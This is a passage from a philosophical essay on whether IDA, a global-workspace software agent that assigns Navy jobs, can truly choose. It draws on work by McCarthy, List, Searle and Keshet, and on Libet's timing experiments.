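In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) argues that the word "self" marks the ways in which a person can think of something *as himself* and doesn't name any single thing. One example is a person's self-image, which he compares to a photograph in an album with "This is me" on the back. A programmer could easily give IDA a file about itself, labeled the same way, but the file alone would not change how IDA selects jobs.

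Velleman also thinks that self-images are partly self-fulfilling, so a man's belief that he is interested in jazz can help make him interested in it. IDA would need a self-model that worked more like this. For example, if IDA had a record of promising a sailor a post on the West Coast, that record might lead a codelet to object to every proposal that would break the promise.

Bratman's answer to Velleman suggests a more useful addition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks certain policies have the authority to speak for an agent because they support her identity over time and specify which of her desires to treat as reasons. IDA already applies Navy policies about jobs and sailors, but a policy of Bratman's kind would be about IDA's own codelets. It might require IDA to ignore the cost codelet whenever a sailor has a sick child, or to disregard a proposal's strength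 in earlier rounds.

If such a policy merely competed with the cost codelet, it would sometimes lose, as the dieter's intention does. It would work better as a rule about which proposals may compete, just as IDA's hard rules determine which vacancies it considers. A proposal excluded by the rule could not win, however strong it was, and IDA would come closer to having the judge it lacks.

Bratman adds that an agent can re-examine the stand she takes on her motives. Chai and Railton observe that natural agents change their ultimate goals as well as their plans, whereas people still set most of the goals of AI systems. LIDA learns by strengthening schemes that led to good results, but engineers could make a thermostat that adjusts itself in a similar way, and nobody would say that it had reconsidered its aims.

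To reconsider its weights, IDA would have to put a proposal such as "give arrival dates more weight" into the workspace, where codelets could object to it. It would then evaluate the proposal by its existing weights, which raises Watson's question of whether the agent identifies with them. People have the same difficulty. They manage because they can question any one value in light of the others, though not all of them at once, and a program might be able to do this too.

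Policies about which candidates count would do the most to answer the original objection, because strength would no longer determine the outcome. The ability to revise those policies would matter when they turned out badly. A self-model would matter mainly because the policies could refer to it.

### Brains without a decider

If choice requires a decider separate from the competing processes, people may not make choices either. *No Central Executive?*, a review of work on perceptual decisions, describes recent findings that decisions emerge from computations spread across many brain areas. In *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions* (posted in 2025, published in 2026), the neuroscientist Tom James goes further and argues that decisions do not cause actions.

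Suppose a woman steps on a sharp object and screams. On his account, activity in her nerves causes both the pain and the scream, so the pain does not cause the scream. He says decisions and actions are related in the same way. Using a comparison from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he says a decision is a description of neural activity, much as a centre of gravity is a description of how an object's parts are arranged. Moving a part of the object changes its centre of gravity, but nobody can move the object by changing its centre of gravity first.

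He also describes a robot with a few simple reflexes. It turns towards a target when it detects one, and when it hits something it reverses and turns away. In a standard environment it doesn't follow walls. But if the targets are usually in small alcoves along the walls, it starts to follow the walls as though it had discovered a strategy, although nobody programmed it to. Tom James recommends that neuroscientists look for mechanisms of this kind in people instead of assuming that behaviour which looks like the result of a decision must come from a decision-making part of the brain.

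He accepts that people make decisions. "Of course they do," he says in Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain*, where he calls talk of decisions a helpful way to describe behaviour. The paper also excludes tasks that involve long reasoning or simulation, so it covers ordering from a menu but not a detailer spending an hour choosing between two jobs for a sailor.

His claim that the brain has no separate decider is the more convincing of the two. As he points out, a decider inside the brain would need another inside it to explain its own decisions, and so on without end. But the lack of a separate decider does not show that decisions cause nothing. The paper opens with a quotation about the molecular theory of heat, which explained temperature by things that do not resemble it. On that theory, a stove's heat consists in the motion of its molecules, and it still causes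 burns because that motion does. Someone who thinks that everything is physical can likewise say that a decision consists in neural activity and causes whatever that activity causes.

Another of Tom James's examples suggests how a whole can act without an extra part to act for it. He says that when a university brings in the police to deal with a protest, its president causes them to come, because the university is only an abstraction. But the president might phone the police as a worried neighbour or in her official role. Only the official call is an act of the university, because the university's rules give her the authority to make it. As in Korsgaard's state, the difference depends on how the people are organised and doesn't require a further official called "the university".

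IDA therefore does not need a decider beyond its codelets. Requiring one would rule out human choice as well, so the objection isn't specific to workspaces. IDA may even have an advantage here, because Franklin's group built a system for making decisions into it. Indiana University quotes Tom James as saying that the wall-following robot makes no decisions because it has no built-in systems for making them.

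A critic who believes in human choice can still argue that people and IDA are organised differently. A human detailer may realise the next morning that she offered a sailor job A only because she was tired of arguing with herself, and she can then reject that motive and write to the sailor again. In IDA, as Franklin describes it, no codelet examines why a job won.

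## Whether a mechanical process can choose

Better organisation would not satisfy every critic. Suppose Franklin's group had given IDA a codelet that examined why each job won, and IDA sometimes changed its mind the next morning. Somebody could still say that IDA is only a mechanism, and that no mechanism chooses, however elaborate it is. This remark can stand for at least four arguments:

1. Determinism: an agent chooses only if it could do something else. IDA's code and inputs allow only one result, so IDA does not choose.
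2. Design: an agent's choices are its own only if its ends are its own. Programmers gave IDA its ends, so any choosing is theirs.
3. Meaning: to choose for a reason, an agent must understand the reason. IDA manipulates symbols that mean nothing to it, so it has no reasons.
4. Commitment: to choose is to take an action as one's own and be answerable for it. IDA produces offers without owning any of them, so it chooses none.

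Most scientists think the human brain is a mechanism too. An argument that would also rule out human choice gives no reason to treat IDA differently from a human detailer.

### When only one result is possible

Given the same code, inputs and timing, IDA always makes the same offer. Scientists disagree about whether brains work that way. According to Mitchell (2025) in *Undetermined*, the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky treats the brain as a preconfigured algorithm with one answer for every situation. Mitchell replies that people meet situations too new for any such algorithm to cover, and that their brains "tune the algorithm" as they go. IDA cannot do this, because its programmers fixed its weights. But LIDA adjusts some of its own settings through experience, and a program can do that deterministically. If physical chance in the brain frees people, an engineer could also connect a program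 to a source of physical chance.

So determinism does not separate brains from machines, though it might still rule out choice in both. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought determinism was compatible with choice because a deterministic machine can have options in a precise sense. McCarthy (2000) models the world as a set of connected devices that send each other signals. He works out what one device *can* do by disconnecting its outgoing lines and considering every sequence of signals that somebody could feed into them. The device can bring about a result if any of those sequences would, even if the device will actually send a different one.

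In his example, three devices exchange numbers, and one of them keeps a running total that starts at 0. Device 1 sends it a 2 and after that always a 1, so the total goes 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and never equals 1. It would have equalled 1 if device 1 had started by sending a 1. Device 1 therefore can make the total 1, but won't. Device 3 cannot make the total 1, because nothing it sends would cancel the 2.

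McCarthy thinks a program that decides by reasoning should apply this sense of "can" to itself. Until it finishes reasoning, it has not computed what it will do, so it has to consider everything its outputs could achieve. David Sher gave a related reason in 1988 on AIList Digest, a mailing list for AI researchers, while summarising the computer scientist Drew McDermott. If a planner's prediction of the future already included its own actions, it would have nothing left to plan, so it must leave them out. Two months later, McCarthy asked there how to program a deterministic robot to learn by reasoning that it could have acted differently and got a better outcome. If nobody could do this, he suggested, robots would always be worse than people at learning from experience.

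What an agent can do depends on where one disconnects the lines. If the break is at a person's joints, she can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would carry her over it. If it is at the nerves leading to her muscles, she can't do that, but she can ride a unicycle even if she has never learned. If it is at an imagined "organ of will" that only issues decisions, she can't dial the President's private number, because she doesn't know it. McCarthy thinks all of these senses are useful. For IDA, a break at the outgoing e-mail would mean that it can offer any job, even one that breaks a Navy rule. A break at the timekeeper's mark would limit it to jobs for which it has built a workable scenario, which is closer to what a sailor means when she asks whether IDA could have offered her something else.

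Incompatibilists will reject all of these senses. Aaron Sloman and Margaret Boden each claimed that AI offers a new understanding of free action that removes its conflict with science. *Fisher's Argument*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, reports Fisher's reply that AI can't do this, because scientific knowledge requires necessity and free action requires possibility. Phobias support Fisher's suspicion. Someone who is terrified of spiders can pick one up in several of McCarthy's senses, since the right nerve signals would move her hand, but most people would say that she can't. Incompatibilists think that in a deterministic world everyone is always in her position. If they are right, that includes the commuter comparing station exits as well as IDA.

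An agent that has options may still not choose between them. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, describes a mechanism that does. One part works out the available actions and their consequences, and another selects the action whose result the agent prefers. For two actions in a situation *s*, the rule is:

Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and otherwise a₂

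McCarthy applies this to "greedy John", who can end up with two million dollars or one million. The function Result gives the outcome of each action without specifying which action John will take, so this part of the theory is nondeterministic. Adding John's preference for wealth makes the whole theory deterministic. The alternatives exist in the theory John uses to decide, and he needs that theory to reach the one action he will actually take.

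By this standard, weighing up whether to walk through bushes that might scratch one's eyes is an exercise of free will, but blinking is not. McCarthy doubted that animals often meet this standard, and he proposed a test for apes. The ape moves a lever that pushes a prize off one side of a shelf or the other, and the prize then bounces off six baffles. Each baffle can be set to deflect the prize in either of two directions, so there are 64 possible settings. If an ape trained on 32 of them and then succeeded on the rest without further practice, one could reasonably conclude that the ape was predicting the prize's path.

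With a program, one can look at the code instead. One tic-tac-toe program might compare its possible moves, while another looks up each position in a table. They could play identically, but McCarthy says only the one that compares moves has free will. IDA's scenario building has the structure he requires, but its behaviour net does not. IDA's final exchange fits his account less well, because a close contest may end with the job that has less support.

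### Could the agent have done otherwise?

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2024) requires more than McCarthy does. A system with free will must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals based on its beliefs and desires. It must sometimes have alternative possibilities. It must also have causal control, meaning that states such as its intentions make the difference to what it does. A competent adult signing a contract normally meets all three conditions, but a sleepwalker does not. List rejects stronger requirements, such as having controlled everything that formed one's character, because nobody could meet them and courts could then hold nobody responsible.

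List reconciles determinism with the ability to do otherwise by distinguishing levels of description. A complete description of a computer's circuits may allow only one next state. Describing the same system as an agent with beliefs, goals and options leaves out most of that detail, so several actions may be consistent with the description. List holds that an agent could have done otherwise if its state, described at this level, leaves more than one action open.

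The earlier contest between two jobs fits this account. Once the threshold, the starting activations and the order of the proposals are fixed, IDA can make only one offer. But if someone knows only that job A is cheaper and that job B lets the sailor arrive on time, either offer is consistent with what she knows. The example also shows a weakness in the account, because both offers remain open only when the description omits a setting that IDA does not control. Alternatives in List's sense may therefore result merely from a coarse description, so whether a system chooses has to depend mostly on his condition of causal control.

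In List's account, a mental state controls an action if the person would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. She would have kept her arm down without that intention, and with it she would have raised her arm even if her neurons had fired slightly differently. IDA's mark on a job meets this condition because IDA offers a job if and only if it has marked it. The codelets' evaluations meet it only when one proposal starts well ahead of the others, since otherwise the threshold can determine the offer.

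List thinks that free agents can still be predictable. His friends know that he dislikes alcoholic drinks and can predict that he will order something else, but he still makes the choice. He also argues that explaining someone's behaviour by her goals assumes that she had several options, evaluated them and took one on that basis. An incompatibilist can reply that this assumption may be false even if the explanation requires it.

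List tests whether a system meets his conditions by asking, in a method adapted from Dennett, whether treating it as an agent explains its behaviour better than the alternatives. He thinks a chess computer fails, because one can describe it equally well as a device with a rule that takes it from each position to the next. McCarthy, by contrast, says that chess programs do have free will. IDA can also be explained in both ways. A sailor who asks why she wasn't offered job A needs to hear that it would have made her late, but IDA's programmers could explain the same result by listing activations and time limits.

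IDA's status should not depend on who is explaining it. List can avoid this dependence, because he also allows that a good explanation may be only evidence of a capacity the system really has. In that case, it makes sense to look for the capacity directly by examining the design, as Sloman recommended in 1985. He pointed out that human-like performance on any finite set of tests does not guarantee human-like performance on others, and that a lookup table cannot be relied on to handle anything unanticipated.

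Some of these disagreements are about the words "free will". List cites the computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum, whose Conscious Turing Machine is a mathematical model of a global workspace. They define free will as "the ability to violate physics", which no deterministic machine has. But they define the exercise of free will as choosing between two or more options, and they think any machine with their architecture can do that.

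Martela's (2025) *Artificial intelligence and free will* applies List's approach to agents built on language models, using two cases. One is Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft. Agents like it set their own goals, break them into plans and change their tactics in response to feedback. The other is the Spitenik, an imagined killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's uncrewed aircraft. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela finds that both seem to meet all three conditions, and that people need to assume such agents have free will to understand and predict them. He calls this functional free will. According to ZME Science, the concept leaves aside whether anyone is "truly free".

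The drone is weak evidence because its capacities are stipulated in its description. Voyager is a better case. Nobody could predict its next move by working through the billions of parameters in its language model, but its current goal often makes the move easy to guess. On List's test, Voyager therefore does better than IDA, whose code a programmer can follow, even though being harder to follow does not make an agent better at weighing reasons.

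*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* argues that List's conditions for free will amount only to functional autonomy, the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without human help. Strong free will would also require an agent to revise its ultimate goals in light of its values, and the paper argues that only a conscious being can do this. It warns that without this distinction, developers could escape blame by saying that the system made the decision.

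Part of this criticism does not apply to List. According to the critique, he denies that high-level states have effects, but his condition of causal control requires them to have effects. He also says that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thinking as well as free will. The warning about developers applies better to Martela, who says that responsibility may move from the developer to the agent. The critique's point about the origin of goals is stronger. A goal that a developer wrote did not originate with the system, however cleverly the system pursues it.

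### Ends that somebody else installed

IDA's programmers gave it the aim of filling Navy jobs cheaply and on time. If a hypnotist gave a human detailer the same aim overnight, many people would hesitate to call her job offers her own. *Carving a Life From Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) describes this as a popular objection to accounts of free will such as Frankfurt's. A brainwashed criminal might want to commit a terrible act and also want that desire to move him. He would meet Frankfurt's conditions, but many people would not consider him free.

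But brainwashing replaces values that the person already had, and IDA had none to replace. Mele gives a closer comparison. A goddess assembles a human embryo so that the resulting man will perform a particular act thirty years later. He grows up and deliberates normally, and he performs the act. If he does not act freely, this can't be because he is a machine, since he is made of the same materials as anyone else. In a deterministic world, the state of things when an ordinary man was conceived also settled what he would do at thirty, although nobody planned it. Some philosophers conclude that neither man is free, and others that both can be. Either way, the design argument applies to people as well as to programs.

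The philosopher Robert Kane, on whom the critique of List relies, holds that free agents must be the ultimate source of their own ends. He thinks people can achieve this through undetermined choices that shape their characters. But a person making her first such choice already has ends she did not choose, so she can be at most a partial source of her later ends.

People do differ from IDA in what they can do about the ends they start with. Edmonds (2000), in *Towards Implementing Free-Will*, treats free will as a matter of degree. He argues that an agent should be free to choose its method of choosing as well as its action, then its method of choosing that method, and so on. He suggests that an evolutionary process inside the agent could gradually produce this ability, which IDA lacks because it always chooses by the same method.

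Sloman thought that questions about design should replace the question of free will. In *Physicalism and the Bogey of Determinism* (1974), he argued that any coherent notion of free will is compatible with determinism. In *How to dispose of the free will issue* (1993), he denied that a single line divides systems with free will from those without it. Designs differ in many ways, several of which concern how agents acquire and compare motives. The table applies four of his questions to IDA, to LIDA as its designers describe it, and to people.

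| Question about the design | IDA | LIDA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it hold several motives and compare them? | Partly, through competing codelets | Partly, through competing codelets | Yes |
| Do its motives have several independent sources? | Yes, all built in | Yes, some of them learned | Yes |
| Can experience change its motives? | No | Yes, in part | Yes |
| Can it change its motives by deliberating? | No | Partly, by adopting long-term goals | Partly |

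Sloman thinks that once we have answered all such questions about a system, nothing remains to be discovered about whether it is "really" free. Fisher could object that Sloman has changed the subject, since none of the answers shows that a deterministic agent could have done otherwise in an incompatibilist's sense. But the answers are more informative than the bare claim that IDA is a mechanism, because they identify something that most people can do and IDA can't.

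### Symbols without meaning

John Searle's argument, unlike those from determinism and design, is meant to distinguish brains from programs. In 1980 he imagined sitting in a room with an English rulebook for answering messages in Chinese, a language he cannot read. The people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but Searle only matches the shapes of characters. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a program also handles symbols by their form. He still accepted that machines can think, since he considered brains to be machines with causal powers that a program alone does not provide.

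If Searle is right, the words "sea duty" in IDA's database mean nothing to IDA. The fact that a sailor has just spent three years at sea then can't be IDA's reason for selecting a shore job. IDA can select the job only because one string of characters matched another. This threatens choice more directly than determinism does, because a fact that means nothing to an agent can hardly be its reason for choosing anything.

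The computer scientist Joseph Keshet makes a similar point with a thermometer in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026). He says that the reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and that a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is malfunctioning rather than mistaken. Keshet also cites the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who argued in 1990 that symbols cannot acquire a meaning of their own from other symbols alone, and that they need a connection to sensing and acting in the world.

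Searle's critics often reply that the whole room understands Chinese, even though the man in it does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, work outdoors and still not understand a word. Others point out that no single neuron understands anything, and List quotes Dennett's remark that each cell in a human body is a "mindless mechanism". This shows that a system can have a mind when its parts do not, but it doesn't show that running a program is enough to give it one. In his 1985 paper, Sloman accepted part of Searle's argument but rejected his other conclusions. He agreed that reliable performance requires machinery with the right causal powers, because a man following the rules might get tired or bored, or make slips.

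The thermometer example applies to some workspace agents more than others. If IDA records a wrong arrival date, nothing in its normal operation is likely to reveal the mistake. A LIDA agent predicts what an action will achieve and lowers its estimate if the result does not appear, so its prediction can be wrong by a standard that the agent itself uses. Shanahan's robot partly meets Harnad's demand, since its simulated camera's images affect how it moves and its movements change those images. Searle could say that all of this is still symbol manipulation, but he would then need to explain what meaning involves beyond such connections and corrections, and how anybody could tell that brains have it and LIDA doesn't.

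### Sampling and commitment

Keshet's argument is mainly about language models. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling procedure then takes one. Some procedures draw at random from the more likely tokens, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. In Keshet's view, none of these procedures involves deliberating or committing to an answer.

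Keshet thinks moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself. Such an agent needs states that are meaningful to it and must be able to regard its actions as its own. He holds that free will, in the sense relevant to responsibility, consists in this kind of agency. He concludes that language models lack free will and are not responsible for what they produce.

Keshet contrasts a person who deliberately deceives somebody with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver can be asked to justify or repudiate what she did. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* describes a similar distinction, taken from the philosopher Susan Wolf, between two attitudes. People feel gratitude or resentment towards one another, whereas a mechanic takes an objective attitude to a car, which it would be absurd to punish.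 But the deception and the seizure both come from human brains, so Keshet's contrast separates some brain processes from others. It does not show that every process in a machine is like the seizure.

Some language models write out intermediate steps before answering, or search through a tree of candidate answers. Keshet says this is still statistical selection. The model generates the steps from learned patterns and selects among candidates by how likely they are, how well they agree or how they score on an external measure. For example, it might generate several explanations and select the most frequent one without understanding them as competing reasons or endorsing the one it selects.

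He is right that counting votes among explanations is not the same as weighing them. But a model could also generate a step that checks whether an answer meets an objection, and then change its answer because of the result of that check. That step would also come from learned patterns. Calling it statistical describes how the model produced it, but leaves open whether it responds to the objection. A detailer's judgement consists of electrical and chemical activity, and she may still be responding to reasons. One way to investigate this is to change the reasons and see whether the answers change. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, did this with moral dilemmas, using a language model with sampling randomness turned off.

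Keshet answers four objections:

- To the objection that treating a system as an agent is useful, he replies that useful predictions do not show that its beliefs mean anything to it.
- Functionalists hold that mental states are defined by their causal roles. He replies that producing the same outputs as a person from the same inputs does not show that a system's states are meaningful to it.
- He accepts the compatibilist view that free will does not require indeterminism, but denies that language models respond to reasons or can regard their actions as their own.
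- To the objection that models produce good moral arguments, he replies that a model may say people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two.

The reply to functionalism is the least successful, because functionalists care about the causal roles of internal states as well as inputs and outputs. They can agree with McCarthy that a lookup table differs from a program that compares moves, even if the two play identically. The example about promises is more troubling for a defender of language models. People contradict themselves too, but they may withdraw one of the claims when others hold them to what they said before. Researchers can test whether a particular model can do the same.

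IDA does not predict tokens or learn its weights from text, so it is not the kind of system Keshet discusses. It resembles greedy decoding in that the coalition with the highest activation wins. But Keshet's argument depends on meaning and ownership, and sampling matters only because he thinks sampling provides neither. A critic could make the same case against IDA, which has no self and does not treat its offers as its own.

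LIDA comes closer to commitment, because Kronsted and colleagues' design lets it store a goal labelled as one it is committed to. Keshet could answer that this label means no more to LIDA than a temperature reading means to a thermometer. The objection about commitment would then depend on the objection about meaning. If LIDA's states can mean something to it, a stored commitment that restricts its later actions is at least the beginning of ownership.

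### Where randomness could help

Adding randomness to IDA would let it do otherwise even in the incompatibilist's sense, but it would not give IDA more control over its offers or better reasons for them. If a random number slightly raised or lowered the activation of every proposal, two sailors with identical records and preferences could get different offers on the same day. In the July 1988 issue of AIList Digest, Sarge Gerbode wrote that he would not consider himself free if his actions were random. The philosopher Steven Horst added that quantum indeterminism does not give believers in free will what they want.

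It matters where randomness enters a decision. In the May issue, Barry Kort proposed a decision system with three parts: one lists possible actions, another evaluates their likely outcomes, and the third tosses a coin to resolve ties. Because the coin toss comes last, it can only pick between options the evaluation rated equal.

In Dennett's two-stage model, set out in *Brainstorms* (1978), a partly random process first brings considerations to mind. The agent then rejects the irrelevant ones, weighs the rest, and decides on that basis. Suppose chance influenced which facts about a sailor reached IDA's workspace. If her father's illness came up, a codelet might object to sending her overseas, and IDA would offer her a job near home. If it did not, IDA would send her overseas. IDA could have done either, and in both cases it would have acted on the considerations in its workspace.

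The model does not satisfy libertarians who want the agent to settle the matter at the moment of decision, because by then the considerations determine the result. It also leaves the sailor's posting partly to luck. The model does not need real randomness, since the evaluation would work just as well if a deterministic program shuffled the considerations in a complicated order. Varying the considerations has a practical benefit, because the agent can find good options that a fixed order of search would miss.

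Sampling could do the same job in a workspace agent built on a language model. The model would sample several proposals, and other processes would support or object to them after the broadcast. Keshet's title would still be correct, since sampling a proposal is not choosing it. But the agent might choose afterwards, if those processes responded to reasons and their support and objections determined which proposal the agent acted on.

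## Whether a choice has to be conscious

An agent that samples several proposals and acts on one because of the reasons for it fits the definition of choosing, which mentions neither awareness nor experience. Baars also requires consciousness, since he equates voluntary choice with conscious choice, and Franklin follows him in *IDA on Will*. A workspace agent may meet this requirement by design if consciousness only takes access, meaning that information is available for reasoning, report and control. Franklin leaves open whether IDA would qualify if consciousness also takes experience.

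Baars's evidence favours access. In *Why volition is a foundation issue for psychology*, he observes that people who lose conscious access to an action also seem to lose voluntary control of it. But a psychologist finds out whether someone has lost consciousness of an action by asking her to describe or change it, which tests access. Experience may well come and go along with access in people. If so, the evidence would be the same whether control depended on access or on experience, and it could not show that experience contributes to control.

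The equation also needs a restriction, because the commuter on her phone arguably chooses the covered exit without being aware of the exits. Baars can answer that her choice is routine and that his equation covers only non-routine choices. Franklin needs only this restricted version, because IDA's final exchange about which job to offer is supposed to be a non-routine choice.

Psychologists do not agree that consciousness belongs in the definition of voluntary action. *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) says that research on volition has no consensus definition, and describes one proposal that lists several contributing features: the agent is conscious of the action, the action is innovative or spontaneous, nothing outside immediately triggers it, and it is directed at a goal or responsive to reasons. If these features only contribute, an action could presumably lack one and still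 be voluntary to some extent. IDA's offers would count as goal-directed but hardly as spontaneous, since a sailor's e-mail starts the process.

### If access is enough

The best support for the access reading comes from the philosopher Neil Levy's account of moral responsibility, which draws on global workspace theory. Eddy Nahmias, Corey Allen and Bradley Loveall discuss Levy's account in a chapter of *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (Feltz, Missal and Sims, 2020). Levy argues that people are responsible for an action only if they are conscious of some of the facts that give it its moral significance. People are conscious of a fact, in his sense, if many of their cognitive systems can use that information. He thinks consciousness matters because it brings together an agent's competing reasons and values while she deliberates.

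Suppose a detailer sends a sailor overseas while the sailor's father is dying. The detailer read about the illness in the sailor's file last week, but it does not come to mind. She therefore doesn't apply her sympathy, her sense of fairness or her knowledge of compassionate postings to it, and her decision reflects only some of her values. IDA has the same weakness whenever a fact is in its working memory but has not won the competition for broadcast. A codelet that could object because of that fact cannot do so until IDA broadcasts it.

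Levy's thesis is about responsibility, and he thinks nobody is responsible for anything in the end, because luck plays too large a part in what people do. His thesis still bears on choice, because responsibility plausibly demands more of an agent than choosing does. If responsibility requires no consciousness beyond access, it would be odd if choice did.

Christian List also denies that experience is necessary, and none of his three conditions for free will mentions it. Daniel Dennett made a similar point in 1984 about imagined robots that lacked consciousness but could evaluate themselves rationally and respond appropriately when people gave them reasons. "Isn't that what freedom hinges upon, whether or not it amounts to consciousness?" he asked. Committees offer some support for this view, since a committee can reject a proposal because it costs too much, and few people believe that the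 committee itself has experiences. The comparison is imperfect because a committee's members do have experiences, and IDA's codelets presumably do not.

Even so, IDA does not have full access consciousness. Its broadcasts are available for controlling what it does and for some reasoning about jobs, but less clearly for report. IDA can write to the sailor about a job, but in Franklin's description it never tells her which proposals lost or why. Access comes in degrees, and a programmer could give IDA more of it.

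### If something has to matter to the agent

Nahmias and colleagues argue that free will requires conscious experience, because a free agent is one to whom things matter, and nothing can matter to an agent that feels nothing. A person who chooses badly may suffer for it or be ashamed, and she can foresee this while she is still choosing. They build on work about caring by Frankfurt and Chandra Sripada, and on Peter Strawson's earlier view that responsibility is based on attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and guilt. In Sripada's example, a man who cares about the plight of Sudanese children is liable to sadness and despair when things get worse for them. A robot might have goals, evaluate its options and reason in complicated ways without any such feelings. Nahmias and colleagues think that such a robot would not really care what it decided and would lack free will.

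Levy has moved some way towards this view. He and the philosopher Joshua Shepherd have suggested that responsible agents need moral knowledge, and that they cannot understand why pleasure and pain matter without conscious experience. This weakens the inference from responsibility to choice only slightly, because the reason is specific to morality. An agent could work out that a sailor would arrive a month late without ever having felt pain.

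The argument from caring is also better suited to freedom than to choice. By hypothesis, the unfeeling robot considers the same options as a person and selects one because of the same facts, but it has no stake in the result. An agent does not seem to need such a stake for a fact to be its reason. A trustee who invests money for a child she has never met may pick a bond because it is safe, and safety is a reason because of the child's interests, whatever happens to her own. Nahmias and colleagues could answer that she at least cares about doing her job properly, and it is hard to describe a human trustee who cares about nothing. Still, a late arrival is bad for the sailor whether or not it is bad for IDA, so it could be a reason for IDA's choice even if IDA cares about nothing.

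### Libet's clock

Both readings assume that consciousness arrives in time to affect the choice. The best-known reason for doubting this comes from *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983). Researchers already knew that when people move at their own pace, a slow negative change in voltage at the top of the scalp, called the readiness potential, can begin a second or more before the movement. The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet wanted to know whether the conscious intention to move begins that early too.

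Six students took part, though one produced few usable recordings. Each watched a spot of light circle a small screen like the second hand of a clock, but once every 2.56 seconds. After the first full turn, the student flexed the fingers or wrist of her right hand whenever she felt like it. In most sessions, the experimenters also told her to "let the urge to act appear on its own". After moving, she reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move. An electrode on her forearm recorded when the muscle became active, and a computer averaged the scalp recordings over 40 movements.

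In other trials the students reported when they felt a weak pulse on the hand. Their reports were about 50 milliseconds too early on average, so *Do We Have Free Will?* (Libet, 1999) corrects the reported times of intention by that amount.

| Event | Time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Potential begins, when the student had done some planning | about 1,050 ms |
| Potential begins, when she had done none | about 550 ms |
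| Reported awareness of wanting to move | about 200 ms (150 ms corrected) |
| Last moment at which the brain can stop the movement | about 50 ms |

The readiness potential began about 350 to 400 milliseconds before the reported intention. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can initiate a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision.

Libet argued that consciousness still has a role, because people can veto a movement after they become aware of the urge to make it. His participants sometimes reported suppressing such an urge. He also had people prepare to move at a set time and then stop themselves 100 to 200 milliseconds beforehand, and a large brain potential appeared even though they didn't move.

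The veto might have an unconscious origin too. Some of Libet's critics accepted this and said that a veto which began unconsciously would still be the person's own choice. Libet rejected that view, arguing that a person has no conscious control over such a process and that nobody holds people responsible for what they do in an epileptic seizure. He proposed instead that unconscious processes may contribute to a conscious veto without determining it. His only evidence for this was the lack of evidence against it, and he wanted it to be true because he shared Baars's assumption that a choice must be conscious. The seizure example does not support that assumption very well, because a seizure is unresponsive to reasons as well as unconscious, and either fact could explain why people excuse it.

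The psychologist Daniel Wegner went further in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002). As Feltz and colleagues summarise his theory, people construct, after the fact, the experience of causing their actions. Unconscious mechanisms produce both the intention and the movement. The person cannot observe these mechanisms, but she notices that the intention regularly precedes the movement and infers that her intention caused it.

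A workspace agent helps test how general Wegner's claim can be. In IDA, the timekeeper receives a proposal only because IDA broadcasts it. If a programmer disabled the broadcast, the timekeeper would mark no job and the sailor would get no offer. Making information globally available can therefore cause an action within a mechanism whose other parts are unconscious. Wegner could accept this about IDA but deny that people work the same way. He could also reply that his claim is about the felt intention, which the example does not address.

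### A proposal rather than a decision

In *IDA on Will*, which responds to a review of Wegner's book and not to the book itself, Franklin thinks that Libet's results support IDA as a model of people. Libet took the start of the readiness potential to be the time of the decision. Franklin takes it to be when an attention codelet, or its counterpart in the brain, settles on an action to propose. During the next 350 to 400 milliseconds, the codelet gathers its coalition and wins the competition for the workspace, and the person then becomes aware of the proposal. In the last 200 milliseconds, the timekeeper waits for objections, and the movement begins if none arrives.

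This gets the order of events right and explains why an urge does not always lead to action. *Free will beyond confusion* (2026) supports Franklin on that point, noting that the potential marks only the initiation of a movement, which does not always lead to its execution, and that some further process must connect the two.

Franklin admits that the durations are harder to explain. He asks why one codelet should need 350 milliseconds to reach consciousness when the next needs only 200. His model would allow extra time on the first pass, because IDA has to set up a behaviour stream for making the decision and can reuse it afterwards. But IDA sets up the stream in response to a broadcast, which Franklin identifies with the moment of phenomenal consciousness. The extra work would therefore come too late to explain a delay before the person is aware of the intention. Franklin ends by asking whether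 people become phenomenally conscious of something only once a structure for responding to it is in place. If they do, he could no longer identify the moment of phenomenal consciousness with the broadcast.

An objection in IDA also has to win a competition of its own, a difficulty he does not raise. If it took 350 milliseconds, like the proposal, it would reach the workspace 150 milliseconds after the hand had moved. Baars and Franklin elsewhere put the shortest full round at 200 milliseconds. Even at that speed, the objection would arrive just as the muscle became active, after the last moment at which, on Libet's account, a person could stop. So either people can object by some route faster than a broadcast, or the timer in Libet's experiment is too short to let anyone object. The second possibility may not trouble Franklin much, since people have little reason to object to flexing a wrist.

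*The performance of mind* (2026) points out that the students consciously intended to move well before the readiness potential began, because they had already agreed to move their hands. On Franklin's model, they had adopted that goal long before, presumably through many broadcasts, and Libet timed only the last small step, which settled exactly when they would move.

### Noise that reaches a threshold

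If the potential is not a sign of planning at all, Franklin's problem with the 350 milliseconds may disappear. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, propose that it mostly reflects random fluctuation. (Dehaene is the neuroscientist who helped turn Baars's theory into a claim about the brain.) In their model, activity in the motor system has a level *x*, which changes from moment to moment like this:

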